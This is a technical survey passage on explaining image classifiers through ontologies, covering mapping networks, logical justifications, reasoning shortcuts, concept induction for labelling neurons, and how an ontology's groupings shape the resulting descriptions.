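The symbol $\models$ means "entails" and $\bot$ is a contradiction. In words, there is some situation in which adding "$x$ is a $C_1$" completes a proof that $x$ is a $C_2$. Without the last line, any concept that causes a contradiction would count as relevant, because contradictory statements entail everything.

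For example, "freight train" is relevant to "type B". Let $A$ contain only the fact that $x$ is a long train. $A$ doesn't entail that $x$ is type B, but $A$ together with the fact that $x$ is a freight train does. A concept is relevant to a network if it is relevant to the concept that corresponds to the network's output. The definition uses axioms and facts but no weights or activations, so the ontology alone determines which concepts are relevant. Experiments are needed to test whether these are the concepts that can be read from the network.

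### What the mapping networks could read

For each main network, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite trained mapping networks for 11 concepts, using 800 labelled drawings for training, 200 for validation and 1,000 for testing. Accuracy was typically highest for relevant concepts and lowest for irrelevant ones. Mapping networks detected reinforced cars, which have double walls, more accurately from the type A network, where the concept is relevant, than from the other two. They could not detect open-roofed cars, which no type depends on, from any of the three. Since all three main networks process the same kind of drawing, these differences must come from the networks themselves.

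One exception was "has a long wagon", which is relevant to type B but was harder to read from that network. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite attribute this to redundancy, because the network had already learned "long train" and "passenger train". Another was "long train", which is irrelevant to type C but readable from the type C network, because most type C trains in the data are long. Both explanations are reasonable, but they came after the results. If any relevant concept that can't be read can be called redundant, and any irrelevant concept that can be read can be attributed to bias in the data, it is hard to say what result would have refuted the hypothesis. The "long train" case also means that a mapping network can succeed through a correlation, because the type C network's final answer would by itself be a fair guide to whether a train is long.

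A network computes its activations from the pixels, so they can make information about the train easier to extract but can't add any. To measure this, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite took the four relevant concepts that mapping networks had read most accurately from each main network. They then trained convolutional networks to recognize the same concepts directly from the drawings, choosing among 22 designs. The mapping networks were usually more accurate, especially with few labelled drawings, so the main networks' activations evidently did make the concepts easier to extract. Some of the advantage may come from features that would help with any question about these drawings, since each main network had trained on 25,000 of them.

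A mapping network with 10,500 inputs might also pick up meaningless patterns. To check for this, De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite covered part of a drawing with a grey square, moved the square around, and recorded how the mapping network's output changed. For a train with one passenger car, the output for "has a passenger car" dropped when the square covered that car. For a train with two long wagons, the output for "has a long wagon" dropped only when the square partly covered both, as it should, because one long wagon is enough for the concept to apply. They made 1,200 maps of these changes and could make sense of 94%. They were judging their own method and knew which concept each map was for, so the exact figure isn't very reliable, but the long-wagon result would be hard to get by accident.

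They also searched for the smallest set of activations that still worked. Their program starts at the main network's last layer and trains a mapping network on all of that layer's activations. It then repeatedly drops the least useful 20% and retrains, and moves back a layer when it stops finding improvements. On average, 5% of the activations were enough for similar accuracy, but the number varied enormously:

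| Main network | Concept | Accuracy, all activations | Accuracy, reduced set | Activations kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | empty train | 99.4% | 99.4% | 2 |
| A | war train | 97.2% | 99.3% | 4 |
| A | has a freight wagon | 93.7% | 92.6% | 453 |
| B | long train | 96.7% | 97.0% | 534 |
| B | freight train | 95.2% | 94.9% | 1,247 |
| C | rural train | 98.2% | 99.2% | 7 |
| C | mixed train | 94.8% | 97.5% | 14 |

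In the ontology, type A trains are exactly the war trains and the empty trains, and type C trains are exactly the rural trains and the mixed trains. In the type A and type C networks, a few activations are enough to identify each of the two alternatives. This is the best sign in the study that a network's internal organization resembles the ontology's, because training never distinguished war trains from empty ones. In the type B network, however, identifying passenger trains, one of its two alternatives, took 1,107 activations.

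### A justification line by line

Once the mapping networks have produced facts about a drawing, a reasoner can try to prove the main network's answer. Let $O'$ be the ontology together with these facts, and let $\varphi$ be the statement that corresponds to the answer. A justification is a set $J \subseteq O'$ such that $J \models \varphi$ and no proper subset of $J$ entails $\varphi$.

Take a drawing $i_1$ that the type B network correctly classifies as type B. From that answer and the ontology, one can infer only that the train is a passenger train or a long freight train. The mapping networks output yes for "long train", yes for "freight train" and no for "passenger train". The reasoner then returns this justification:

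1. $\mathsf{LongTrain}(i_1)$. This fact comes from a mapping network.
2. $\mathsf{FreightTrain}(i_1)$. So does this one.
3. $\mathsf{LongFreightTrain} \equiv \mathsf{LongTrain} \sqcap \mathsf{FreightTrain}$. This axiom defines long freight trains as trains that are both long and freight, so by lines 1 and 2 the train is a long freight train.
4. $\mathsf{TypeB} \equiv \mathsf{PassengerTrain} \sqcup \mathsf{LongFreightTrain}$. This axiom defines type B as passenger trains or long freight trains, so the train is type B.

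The proof requires all four lines. The justification leaves out the fact that $i_1$ is not a passenger train because the proof does not depend on it.

A drawing can have several justifications. If a mapping network had wrongly output "passenger train" for $i_1$, that fact and line 4 would have formed a second one. Its conclusion would be true but one of its premises false. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite call a justification correct if every concept it uses was read correctly, and they tested 1,000 drawings per network:

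| Main network | All justifications correct | Some correct | None correct | No justification found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85.5% | 14.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| B | 94.2% | 2.1% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| C | 90.6% | 8.9% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

These results are good, but they measure only whether the facts are true of the drawing. They would be the same if the type B network had reached its answers without combining "long" and "freight", because the proof doesn't use the network's answer as a premise. Every drawing in the test also belonged to the type in question, so the table doesn't show how often the method would produce a convincing justification for a wrong answer.

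De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite describe the results as "plausible and understandable justifications" that do not necessarily represent how the networks reach their outputs. They compare them to the reasons people come up with when asked to explain a choice they have already made. They also point out that one can describe the same geometric fact in Cartesian or polar coordinates, and both descriptions can be useful even though probably neither matches how a person pictured the fact beforehand.

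Facts from mapping networks can reveal differences between networks that the training labels can't. Leite, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Logic Based Explanations for Neural Networks*, trained 50 networks on images with the label "on". The ontology gave two definitions of this label, one requiring something at the top left or top right to be on, and the other requiring something at the bottom left or bottom right to be on. They then recovered a definition for each network using concept induction, which learns logical definitions from examples. The program always learned the same definition from the dataset's own labels, but it learned different ones from the mapping networks' outputs. These used the top pair, the bottom pair or other combinations, in shares of 22%, 42% and 36% (not necessarily in that order). One natural explanation is that a network that relies on the top pair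 doesn't need to keep the bottom pair readable. Errors by the mapping networks could also account for some of the variety.

The method has since been applied to photographs as well as drawings. *RevelioNN* (Agafonov and Ponomarev, 2023) presents a software library that applies it to standard convolutional networks, including one trained on photographs of pizza. A single larger mapping network can read all the concepts at once, and the program ranks the possible justifications by the probabilities of the concepts they use. The method still needs an ontology that defines the network's output in terms of the other concepts, and images labelled with all of those concepts. Mapping networks also make more errors with photographs. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite warn that outside a controlled setting the facts read from the network may contradict the ontology, and a program would then have to discard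 some of them before it could prove anything sensible.

### Right answers through wrong symbols

The false "passenger train" premise is a small case of a more general problem, which is clearest in systems that compute their answers from symbols. In such a neurosymbolic system, a neural network $f$ processes the input $x$, a function $g$ turns the network's numbers into symbols, and a program $p$ computes the answer from the symbols. Bembenek and Murray (2024), in *Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers*, distinguish two ways of being right. If $o(x)$ is the correct answer and $\alpha(x)$ the correct symbols, the system is

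- output correct on $x$ if $p(g(f(x))) = o(x)$, and
- symbol correct on $x$ if $g(f(x)) = \alpha(x)$.

Suppose a system adds a handwritten 3 and a handwritten 5. If the network reads both digits as 4, the program still outputs the correct answer, 8, but the explanation "4 + 4 = 8" doesn't match the picture. Symbol correctness guarantees a correct answer when the program itself is correct, but the system can also reach a correct answer without it.

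A network can also give the right answer on every input while misreading the symbols. Take a program that reports whether two handwritten bits differ. If the network reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0, all of its answers are still correct. Training on answers alone can't correct this, because both readings give the same answers. Sums give more information, since only 0 + 0 makes 0, but Bembenek and Murray still found the problem when they tried three training methods on 30,000 pairs of digits labelled only with their sums. With 100 different starting points, two of the methods produced 7 and 6 networks whose accuracy on sums was at least 30 percentage points above their accuracy on symbols. In the typical failure, the network reads a digit sometimes too high and sometimes too low by the same amount, so the errors cancel in about half of the sums.

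The type B axioms have the same kind of gap. The definition of a long freight train uses "long train" and "freight train" in the same way, so swapping their mapping networks would not change which trains the reasoner proves to be long freight trains.

Researchers now mostly call such failures reasoning shortcuts. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give the example of a car that must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. If its network outputs "red light" for both, the car always stops when it should. But if a new rule lets the car proceed in an emergency as long as there are no pedestrians, the same network would let it drive at a person, because it never outputs "pedestrian". Accuracy on the original task does not reveal this problem. One can instead check the rules for symmetries that allow concepts to be swapped, but *Constraint-Based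 Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

The direct remedy is to label the intermediate concepts, and mapping networks already learn from such labels. A mapping network trained on 800 drawings labelled "freight train" or not is unlikely to confuse freight with length. But a neurosymbolic system uses its symbols to compute its answer, whereas a main network doesn't use the outputs of its mapping networks. Deleting them would leave the type B network's answers unchanged. Its mapping networks can therefore be symbol correct on every drawing while the main network reaches "type B" some other way.

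### Following concepts through the layers of larger networks

Small trained classifiers can also track where in a network a concept becomes readable. Chorna, Tarelkina and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Mechanistic Interpretability Using Structured Knowledge Graphs*, built a tool called BAGEL that does this for networks such as AlexNet, VGG16 and DenseNet. For each layer and concept, BAGEL trains a logistic regression, in effect a mapping network with one neuron. It then compares two numbers for each class $y$ and concept $c$. One is the share of the class's images that contain the concept. The other is the average probability that the classifier for layer $\ell$ gives the concept on those $N_y$ images:

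$$p_{\text{data}}(c \mid y) = \frac{N_{y,c}}{N_y} \qquad\qquad p^{(\ell)}_{\text{model}}(c \mid y) = \frac{1}{N_y} \sum_{x \in y} p^{(\ell)}_c(x)$$

BAGEL draws the results as a graph that links classes to concepts. A link's colour shows whether the association passes a threshold (usually 0.5) in the data, the layer or both. Unlike an ontology, the graph has no hierarchy or axioms, so a reasoner couldn't derive a justification from it.

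In a DenseNet trained to tell huskies from wolves, the graph linked "forest", "mountain" and "wood" to a class more strongly in a late layer than in the data. A ResNet trained on two kinds of fox gave similar results for "brown" and "forest". Chorna and colleagues suggest that these networks may rely too much on colours and backgrounds.

At least some of these links may result from how BAGEL trains its classifiers. It uses "balanced" weights, which treat every concept as if it appeared in half of the images and so raise the predicted probabilities of rare concepts. Suppose "forest" appears in 30% of wolf pictures and 10% of husky pictures, with equal numbers of each. A classifier that could only tell wolves from huskies would then give "forest" a probability of about 0.63 on wolf pictures. The link between wolves and forests would pass the threshold in the layer but not in the data, even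 though the layer contained no information about forests beyond the animal's class. For photographs without concept labels, BAGEL relies on CLIP to decide which concepts are present, so CLIP's mistakes become errors in BAGEL's record of what the data contains.

The order in which concepts appear is better supported. Chorna and colleagues found colours and textures mainly in early layers and object parts in later ones. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, found a similar order in four vision transformers, a newer kind of network in which even the first layer can combine information from the whole image. Instead of training classifiers, they labelled individual neurons with the word that best matched the images that activated them most. The early layers had fewer than 100 different labels, and the late layers had about twice as many. In the first layer of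 one network, "green" described 19 neurons. Colours had almost disappeared by the last layer, where objects, plants and animals dominated.

Dorszewski and colleagues also trained several of the networks further on narrower tasks, which roughly tests the idea that networks keep what is relevant. After training on eight types of blood cell, the transformers had fewer different labels overall. The share of neurons labelled with colours and textures rose, and the share labelled with objects, organisms and activities fell. After training on 200 bird species, the share labelled with colours also rose, but the share labelled with plants and animals rose only a little. Labels for single neurons can miss a lot, because a concept that takes 1,247 activations to read, such as "freight train" in the type B network, may have no neuron of its own.

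Chorna and colleagues caution that detecting a concept in a layer doesn't confirm that the network uses it to decide. Testing this requires changing the activations and checking whether the output changes. *On Modifying a Neural Network's Perception* (2023) proposes a way to do this for concepts that people choose, and tests it on artificial images and ImageNet. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence in Deep Vision Networks* (2025) describes edits to a ResNet18's activations for a photograph that it had correctly labelled "driveway" with a score of 0.69. Replacing the activity for "road" with activity for "building" changed the top label to "apartment building" (0.22). Replacing the activity for "building" with activity for "airplane" instead changed it to "runway" (0.57). The pixels stayed the same, so the new labels must come from the edited activations.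 One photograph can't show how often such edits work, but the result is evidence that the network uses these concepts, which a mapping network's accuracy can't provide.

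## Learning logical descriptions of classes and neurons from examples

A mapping network can detect only a concept that someone chose in advance and labelled in several hundred images. In concept induction, a program finds the concept by searching for a logical expression, in an ontology's terms, that covers one group of images and excludes another. The expression describes a class if the images are grouped by the classifier's top label, or a neuron if they are grouped by that neuron's activation.

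### A case worked by hand

Sarker and colleagues published a case small enough to work through on paper. It uses six photographs from ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which people have marked the objects:

| Image | Scene | Objects recorded |
|---|---|---|
| $p_1$ | outdoor warehouse | road, window, door, wheel, sidewalk, truck, box, building |
| $p_2$ | outdoor warehouse | tree, road, window, timber, building, lumber |
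| $p_3$ | outdoor warehouse | hand, sidewalk, clock, steps, door, face, building, window, road |
| $n_1$ | indoor warehouse | shelf, ceiling, floor |
| $n_2$ | indoor warehouse | box, floor, wall, ceiling, product |
| $n_3$ | indoor warehouse | ceiling, wall, shelf, floor, product |

Concept induction then takes four steps:

1. Choose the positive images $P$ and the negative images $N$. Here the outdoor warehouses are positive and the indoor ones negative.
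2. Attach the images to an ontology $K$. Each image and each object becomes an individual, and the relation "contains" links them. Sarker and colleagues used SUMO, a general-purpose ontology of about 25,000 terms, and added the objects it lacked.
3. Search for a class expression $E$ such that $K \models E(p)$ for every $p$ in $P$ and $K \not\models E(n)$ for every $n$ in $N$.
4. Score the candidates, since often no expression meets both conditions. A common score is coverage, the share of all images that the expression puts on the correct side:

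$$\text{coverage}(E) = \frac{|\{p \in P : K \models E(p)\}| + |\{n \in N : K \not\models E(n)\}|}{|P \cup N|}$$

In the next table, $\exists$ means "at least one" and $\forall$ means "every", so $\exists \mathsf{contains}.\mathsf{Road}$ is the class of images that contain at least one road.

| Expression | Positives covered | Negatives excluded | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\exists \mathsf{contains}.\mathsf{Box}$ | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0.50 |
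| $\exists \mathsf{contains}.\mathsf{Door}$ | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.83 |
| $\exists \mathsf{contains}.(\mathsf{Door} \sqcup \mathsf{Timber})$ | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
| $\exists \mathsf{contains}.\mathsf{Road}$ | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
| $\exists \mathsf{contains}.\mathsf{Transitway}$ | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |
| $\forall \mathsf{contains}.\neg\mathsf{Floor}$ | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 |

The fifth expression uses the ontology, because no annotator wrote "transitway" but SUMO lists roads as a kind of transitway. The last expression, "contains nothing that is a floor", holds only if the program treats the object lists as complete.

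DL-Learner, the search program that Sarker and colleagues used, is biased toward short expressions. It returned ten with perfect scores. Three name objects that all the outdoor pictures share (road, window and building), two rule out a floor or a ceiling, and five use broader SUMO classes. One of these is "self-connected object", defined in SUMO as anything that isn't in two or more disconnected parts. Most shelves would fit that definition too, so the expression can separate the outdoor pictures from the indoor ones only because the ontology, as they used it, didn't place the indoor objects under that class.

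A network that responds to roads has learned something different from one that responds to the absence of a ceiling, but we can't tell the two apart from these six pictures. An expression can also get a perfect score on an arbitrary grouping. If the positives were $p_1$, $p_2$ and $n_3$, for example, "contains a truck, or contains timber, or contains both a wall and a shelf" would have a coverage of 1. An expression built from "and", "or" and "not" can separate any two groups of images as long as no image in one has the same description as an image in the other.

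### First experiments without a network

Sarker and colleagues ran four more experiments, with 12 to 20 photographs each. For market scenes, one of the expressions DL-Learner found was "contains a sentient agent", because every market picture shows people. One of the warehouse pictures also shows a man driving a forklift, but he is missing from the annotations. For mountain scenes, DL-Learner found "contains a body of water", because all four mountain pictures happen to include a river or a lake. They suggest that such an expression could help a reader catch likely mistakes, for example with pictures that show a lake but no mountain.

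However, they took the scene labels from ADE20K and assumed that a trained network had produced them. "Contains a body of water" is therefore a fact about four photographs and their labels. The experiments show that concept induction can turn lists of objects into short, readable descriptions, but they can't show what a network learned because they didn't use one.

### Imitating a classifier with queries

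*Searching for explanations of black-box classifiers in the space of semantic queries* applies a related method to the outputs of real classifiers. A query retrieves the items in a knowledge base that meet certain conditions. The method searches for a query that retrieves the same items the classifier put in a class, and this query is then used as a rule. Such rules are called global because they describe how the classifier treats a whole class, not why it gave one answer. For example, a rule might be that images with an animal and a household item are classed as domestic animals. The ontology lists elephants as animals and chairs as household items, so the rule would also apply to a picture of an elephant next to a chair, and a reader can see that the classifier might get that picture wrong.

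The conditions in a query can include relations, such as one line intersecting another, but they can be combined only with "and". The search starts with the full description of each item in the class. It then repeatedly merges similar descriptions, keeping only what they have in common, much as the lowest common ancestor of two labels represents what they share.

Let $A$ be the items that a query retrieves and $C$ the items that the classifier put in the class. Three scores compare them:

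$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|C|} \qquad \text{degree} = \frac{|A \cap C|}{|A \cup C|}$$

The paper's example is a classifier that decides from the sound of a cough whether a patient should see a doctor. Patient 1 has a sore throat, patient 2 is short of breath, and patient 3 has both. Patients 4 and 5 have a sore throat with a dry or a loose cough. The classifier refers patients 3, 4 and 5. The ontology lists coughs and shortness of breath as lung findings.

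| Query | Patients retrieved | Precision | Recall | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sore throat and a lung finding | 3, 4, 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| cough | 4, 5 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| sore throat | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| short of breath | 2, 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

The first query matches the classifier's predictions perfectly, but the classifier received only sound. If every patient with a sore throat also had a short recording, "short recording and a lung finding" would fit equally well. The paper acknowledges that its rules might best be called summaries of predictions. It also warns that richer descriptions make it easier to find a rule that fits by coincidence.

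### How well the rules imitate

One test used a table of 8,124 mushrooms and a small network that classified all of them correctly. It measured fidelity, the share of new mushrooms on which the rules and the network agree. Rules learned from 100 mushrooms reached 92.7%, below the 94.5 to 97.6% of three other methods. With 1,000 mushrooms, fidelity rose to 100%, using nine rules with about 14 conditions each. RuleMatrix, one of the other methods, reached 99.9% with six rules of one or two conditions. Because the mushroom data had no hierarchy of concepts, the test showed how well the rules imitate the network but couldn't show what an ontology adds.

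The strongest evidence comes from CLEVR-Hans3, a set of computer-generated pictures of cubes, cylinders and spheres with a deliberately misleading cue. A picture belongs to class 1 if it has a large cube and a large cylinder. In the training pictures for this class the large cube is always grey, but in the test pictures it can have any colour. A ResNet put 125 test pictures in class 1, and the best rule without exceptions was "a large grey cube, a large cylinder and a large metal object", which covered 83 of them. The researchers then removed one condition at a time:

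| Conditions | Pictures in class 1 | Other pictures |
|---|---|---|
| large grey cube, large cylinder, large metal object | 83 | 0 |
| large grey cube, large cylinder | 93 | 0 |
| large cube of any colour, large cylinder, large metal object | 108 | 547 |

Removing the metal object from the rule improved it, but removing "grey" ruined it, so the network had evidently learned to associate the class with a grey cube. For class 3, which has no misleading cue, the rule with the highest degree was the class's true definition. Its two exceptions were both pictures containing a large grey cube.

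This is good evidence about a network's behaviour because colour varied independently of shape in the test pictures and the vocabulary of size, colour, shape and material covered nearly everything that distinguishes the objects. Natural photographs offer neither advantage. In a third test, a scene-recognition ResNet classified 273 photographs as "desert road" or "desert sand", and the descriptions of the photographs came from human annotations and WordNet. The best rule for "desert road" by degree was "contains an animal", with a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.84. For "desert sand", the rule "contains a physical entity" had perfect recall but was useless because it was true of every photograph.

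The rule about animals describes only how photographs with the two desert labels differ, because the test included no others. It doesn't imply that the network would label a dog on a sofa "desert road". Heatmaps of the pixels that affected the label highlighted giraffes in some photographs, but in another the network seemed to respond mostly to dry grass. The paper suggests that mislabelled training pictures of desert vegetation may have caused the association.

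### From a class to a single neuron

To describe a neuron, a program divides the images by the neuron's activation instead of the classifier's output. Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024) did this in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* for a ResNet that classifies ADE20K photographs into ten types of scene, such as kitchens, bathrooms and streets, with 86% accuracy. They examined a late layer with 64 neurons, because late layers tend to respond to whole objects.

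For each neuron, Dalal and colleagues selected examples from a set of 1,370 images. The positives were images that produced at least 80% of the neuron's maximum activation, the negatives were those that produced at most 20%, and the rest were ignored. The ontology was a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia, and each image was linked to it through the names of the objects that annotators had listed. The network never received these annotations. DL-Learner can't handle an ontology this large, so they used ECII, a faster program that considers fewer kinds of expression.

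Fifty of the neurons were active for at least one image, and each got the expression with the highest coverage as its label. To test the labels on new pictures, Dalal and colleagues searched Google Images for each label and ran most of the results through the network. They counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of its own pictures activated the neuron. Neuron 1 was labeled "crosswalk", and 165 of 186 crosswalk pictures (89%) activated it, compared with 29% of the pictures for other labels.

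All 50 labels had a coverage of at least 0.96, but only 20 passed this test. For 11 neurons, pictures matching the label activated the neuron less often than other pictures did. Neuron 60 had the label "paper towels and jar", with a coverage of 0.999, but none of the 87 new pictures activated it.

The coverage score is part of the problem. The positive sets were much smaller than the negative sets, so coverage depends mainly on excluding negatives. With five positives and 995 negatives, an expression that is false of every image has a coverage of 0.995. Small differences in coverage are also nearly meaningless. For neuron 1, "crosswalk" scored 0.994 and "bushes" 0.993, but only 48% of bush pictures activated the neuron. The new pictures were needed to tell which of the 50 expressions were reliable.

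### What a confirmed label means

A picture seems to have counted as activating a neuron if it produced any activation above zero. The paper's tables give a stricter threshold, more than 80% of the neuron's maximum, but other figures in the same tables don't fit this. For neuron 8, 54% of the pictures for other labels count as activating, although their median activation is 0.32 and the average for the neuron's own pictures is 5.26.

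The test also ignores how often other pictures activate the neuron. Neuron 43 passed as "central reservation", the strip between the two sides of a highway, with 96% for its own pictures and 85% for the others. Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024), in *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, describe this as high recall with possibly low precision, and propose giving users the probability that an activation really means the label. That probability depends on how common the object is. If one picture in 20 showed a crosswalk, then by the figures for neuron 1 only about one activation in seven would come from a crosswalk:

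$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.887}{0.05 \times 0.887 + 0.95 \times 0.289} \approx 0.14$$

A strong activation is better evidence than a weak one that a picture matches a neuron's label. In a second test, on pictures that Dalal and colleagues had set aside, neuron 1 had a median activation of 4.13 for crosswalks and zero for other pictures. For 19 of the 20 confirmed labels, all except "building", activation was significantly higher for pictures that matched the label than for those that didn't.

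### Two labels for the same neuron

Dalal and colleagues compared concept induction with two other ways to label the same neurons. One, CLIP-Dissect, uses the image-and-text network CLIP to choose from 20,000 common English words. For the other, they gave the language model GPT-4 the object lists for the positive images and for one negative image per scene, and asked it to name what the positives had and the negatives lacked. They then put all the labels through the same tests.

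| | Concept induction | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a confirmed label | 20 | 8 | 27 |
| Different labels among these | 19 | 5 | 14 |
| Neurons that also passed the second test | 19 | 8 | 25 |

Dalal and colleagues conclude that concept induction did best, which is true if the aim is a varied set of labels, but GPT-4 labeled more neurons. GPT-4's labels are more repetitive because many name whole scenes, such as "kitchen" or "bathroom".

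The overlap between the methods matters more for what the network learned. Sixteen neurons have a confirmed label from both concept induction and GPT-4, and the two labels differ every time. These are four of them, with the share of the label's own pictures that activated the neuron and, after the slash, the share of other pictures:

| Neuron | Concept induction | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | crosswalk (89% / 29%) | street scene (92% / 30%) |
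| 8 | shower stall and cistern (100% / 53%) | bathroom (99% / 48%) |
| 30 | teapot and saucepan (81% / 48%) | kitchen (91% / 42%) |
| 41 | open fireplace and coffee table (89% / 16%) | living room (95% / 42%) |

This network learned to tell bathrooms from kitchens, so a neuron could plausibly respond to bathrooms in general. Such a neuron would also respond to most pictures of shower stalls, because shower stalls are usually in bathrooms. The label "shower stall and cistern" could therefore pass the test even if it isn't what the neuron represents. Concept induction was unlikely to find "bathroom", because the images were linked to the ontology only through the objects in them. Researchers could distinguish between the two labels by testing the neuron on pictures in which the object and the scene don't go together, such as a shower stall in a showroom or a bathroom without a shower.

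A concept can also be spread over several neurons. Dalal and colleagues trained small classifiers, much like mapping networks, to detect each concept from all 64 activations. The classifiers detected fire hydrants with an accuracy of 93 to 96%. Neuron 20, whose label was "fire hydrant", activated for only 6% of hydrant pictures. So the layer can hold information about hydrants even though neuron 20's label is wrong.

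Some methods compare regions within an image instead of whole images. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, look for a formula such as "(cat and white) or dog" that matches the regions where a neuron is active. This can identify a neuron that responds to the bushes beside a crosswalk, which a label for the whole picture can't. The method works for convolutional layers, where activations have a location. However, the match was poor for 512 neurons in a scene classifier, where the strongest activations and the best formula overlapped by only 0.07 to 0.08 on average (1 is a perfect match). The method uses a second network to mark the regions, so it doesn't need human annotations, but this adds the second network's mistakes.

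### Repeating the neuron study

In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026) repeated the procedure with another network and another collection of scenes, SUN2012. They confirmed labels for 32 of 64 neurons, and 29 of these also passed the second test. The 32 neurons have 24 different labels, while the earlier study confirmed 20 neurons with 19 different labels. The paper compares its 32 neurons with the earlier study's 19 labels instead of its 20 neurons.

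The method works on more than one network. But for 18 of the 32 neurons, more than half of the pictures for other labels also activated the neuron. Six neurons were labeled "snowy mountain" and two "skyscraper", both of which are on the classifier's list of ten scenes. Neurons for these scenes are to be expected near the end of the network, since its output depends on them. "Crosswalk" is more interesting, because it wasn't a training label and only 23% of the pictures for other labels activated its neuron. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026) applies the same approach to networks that recognize music genres and instruments.

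### Textures instead of objects

Earlier work had shown that networks trained on photographs of crops, weeds and flowers could often classify a patch of 20 by 20 pixels that contained little but background. In *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (November 2026) looked for descriptions of the neurons that respond to such patches, using measurable properties of the image instead of objects.

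A program computed 338 measurements for each patch, such as the strength of its edges or the coarseness of its texture. It divided each measurement's range into intervals and entered these in an ontology as classes. An induced expression is therefore a condition such as a certain texture measurement being between 0.105 and 0.150. The study covered five collections of photographs, five patch positions and four network designs, with 50 neurons from each of three depths.

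The rules for choosing positives and negatives were almost the same as in 2024, but the test was stricter in one respect. For 30% of the patches, which the search hadn't used, activation had to be significantly higher when the expression was true, and the difference also had to be large enough. The measure of size was Cliff's delta, where $a^+$ and $a^-$ are activations for random patches that do and don't satisfy the expression:

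$$\delta = P(a^+ > a^-) - P(a^+ < a^-)$$

The minimum was 0.33, so, ignoring ties, a patch that satisfies the expression has a higher activation than one that doesn't about two times in three. Of 105,000 combinations of a neuron and a family of measurements, 48,013 reached this test, and 13,164 of those (27.4%) passed. Chance alone should make at most about 5% significant. Zernike moments, which describe shape, contributed nothing because every expression the search returned for them was "thing", the class that covers everything.

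The average pass rate was 40.2% for middle layers, 26.9% for the next depth and 12.0% for deep layers. Some of this decline comes from the study's design, in which a language model, Claude Sonnet, chose which measurements to test at each depth. Edges and Gabor filters, which measure stripes of a given width and direction, had the highest pass rates (64.5% and 60.9%), but the study tested them only in the middle layers. Pass rates also fell for measurements tested at all three depths, so the design doesn't explain all of the decline. For example, the rate for Tamura features, which describe how coarse or directional a texture looks, fell from 55.2% to 46.6% and then 33.6%.

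The pass rate measures how well a vocabulary suits a layer, so the texture vocabulary suits middle layers better than deep ones. Deep neurons that fail may still represent something specific. A neuron that responds to crosswalks, for example, would probably fail because no interval of edge strength or coarseness identifies them.

The pass rates also don't match how much each network is known to depend on background. The second column below shows how far each network's accuracy on patches exceeded chance. The last column, calculated from the study's counts, shows the pass rates without the requirement for a minimum difference.

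| Photographs | Patch accuracy above chance | Passed the full test | Significant difference of any size |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop | 41.1 points | 29.0% | 29.1% |
| OpenSprayer | 20.2 points | 22.0% | 38.9% |
| Cassava | 13.6 points | 19.2% | 53.7% |
| Sugarcane | 7.8 points | 40.5% | 54.8% |
| Oxford flowers | 0.7 points | 28.0% | 47.4% |

With only five collections, a moderate relationship could easily go unnoticed. The ranking also depends on the criterion, since Cassava moves from last place to second if small differences count. But there is little reason to expect a match, because the pass rate counts neurons whose activity follows some texture, whether or not the network uses them to decide. A network could depend heavily on one background cue that only a few neurons respond to, and still have a low pass rate.

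## How the ontology's coverage and mistakes shape the description

The agricultural study could describe neurons only by texture because its ontology contained only texture measurements. The ontology limits descriptions built from labels or output scores in the same way, and the six-label example is small enough to show how much it limits them.

### One output, three descriptions

The six-label ontology groups its labels by kind. Another author could group them by use, with beagle and tabby cat as pets, husky and dog sled as transport, and sofa and park bench as seating. A third could group them by place, with beagle, tabby cat and sofa indoors and the other three outdoors. These are the lowest common ancestors for four pairs of labels, with a dash where a pair shares only "thing":

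| Labels | By kind | By use | By place |
|---|---|---|---|
| beagle, husky | dog | – | – |
| beagle, tabby cat | animal | pet | indoors |
| husky, dog sled | – | transport | outdoors |
| tabby cat, sofa | – | – | indoors |

Descriptions based on the output scores are just as sensitive to the ontology. The earlier husky photograph scored 0.34 for "beagle", 0.30 for "husky", 0.21 for "tabby cat" and 0.10 for "sofa". With a threshold of 0.5, the climbing rule moves up one step from "beagle" to "dog" (0.64), "pet" (0.55) or "indoors" (0.65), depending on the ontology. "Dog" is true, but "indoors" is false if the husky is standing in snow. "Pet" may well be true of this husky, but it would count as an error under the second ontology, which lists huskies as transport.

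At a threshold of 0.6, the description keeps "dog" and "indoors" but replaces "pet" with "thing". Someone who had only the second ontology might conclude that the classifier had recognized almost nothing. None of the three groupings is wrong, so fixing errors in an ontology can't stop the description from depending on which groupings the ontology uses.

### Missing concepts

Symbolic mirroring returned nothing when a label was missing from its ontology, and Martie and colleagues conclude that such a system needs "conceptually wide" knowledge.

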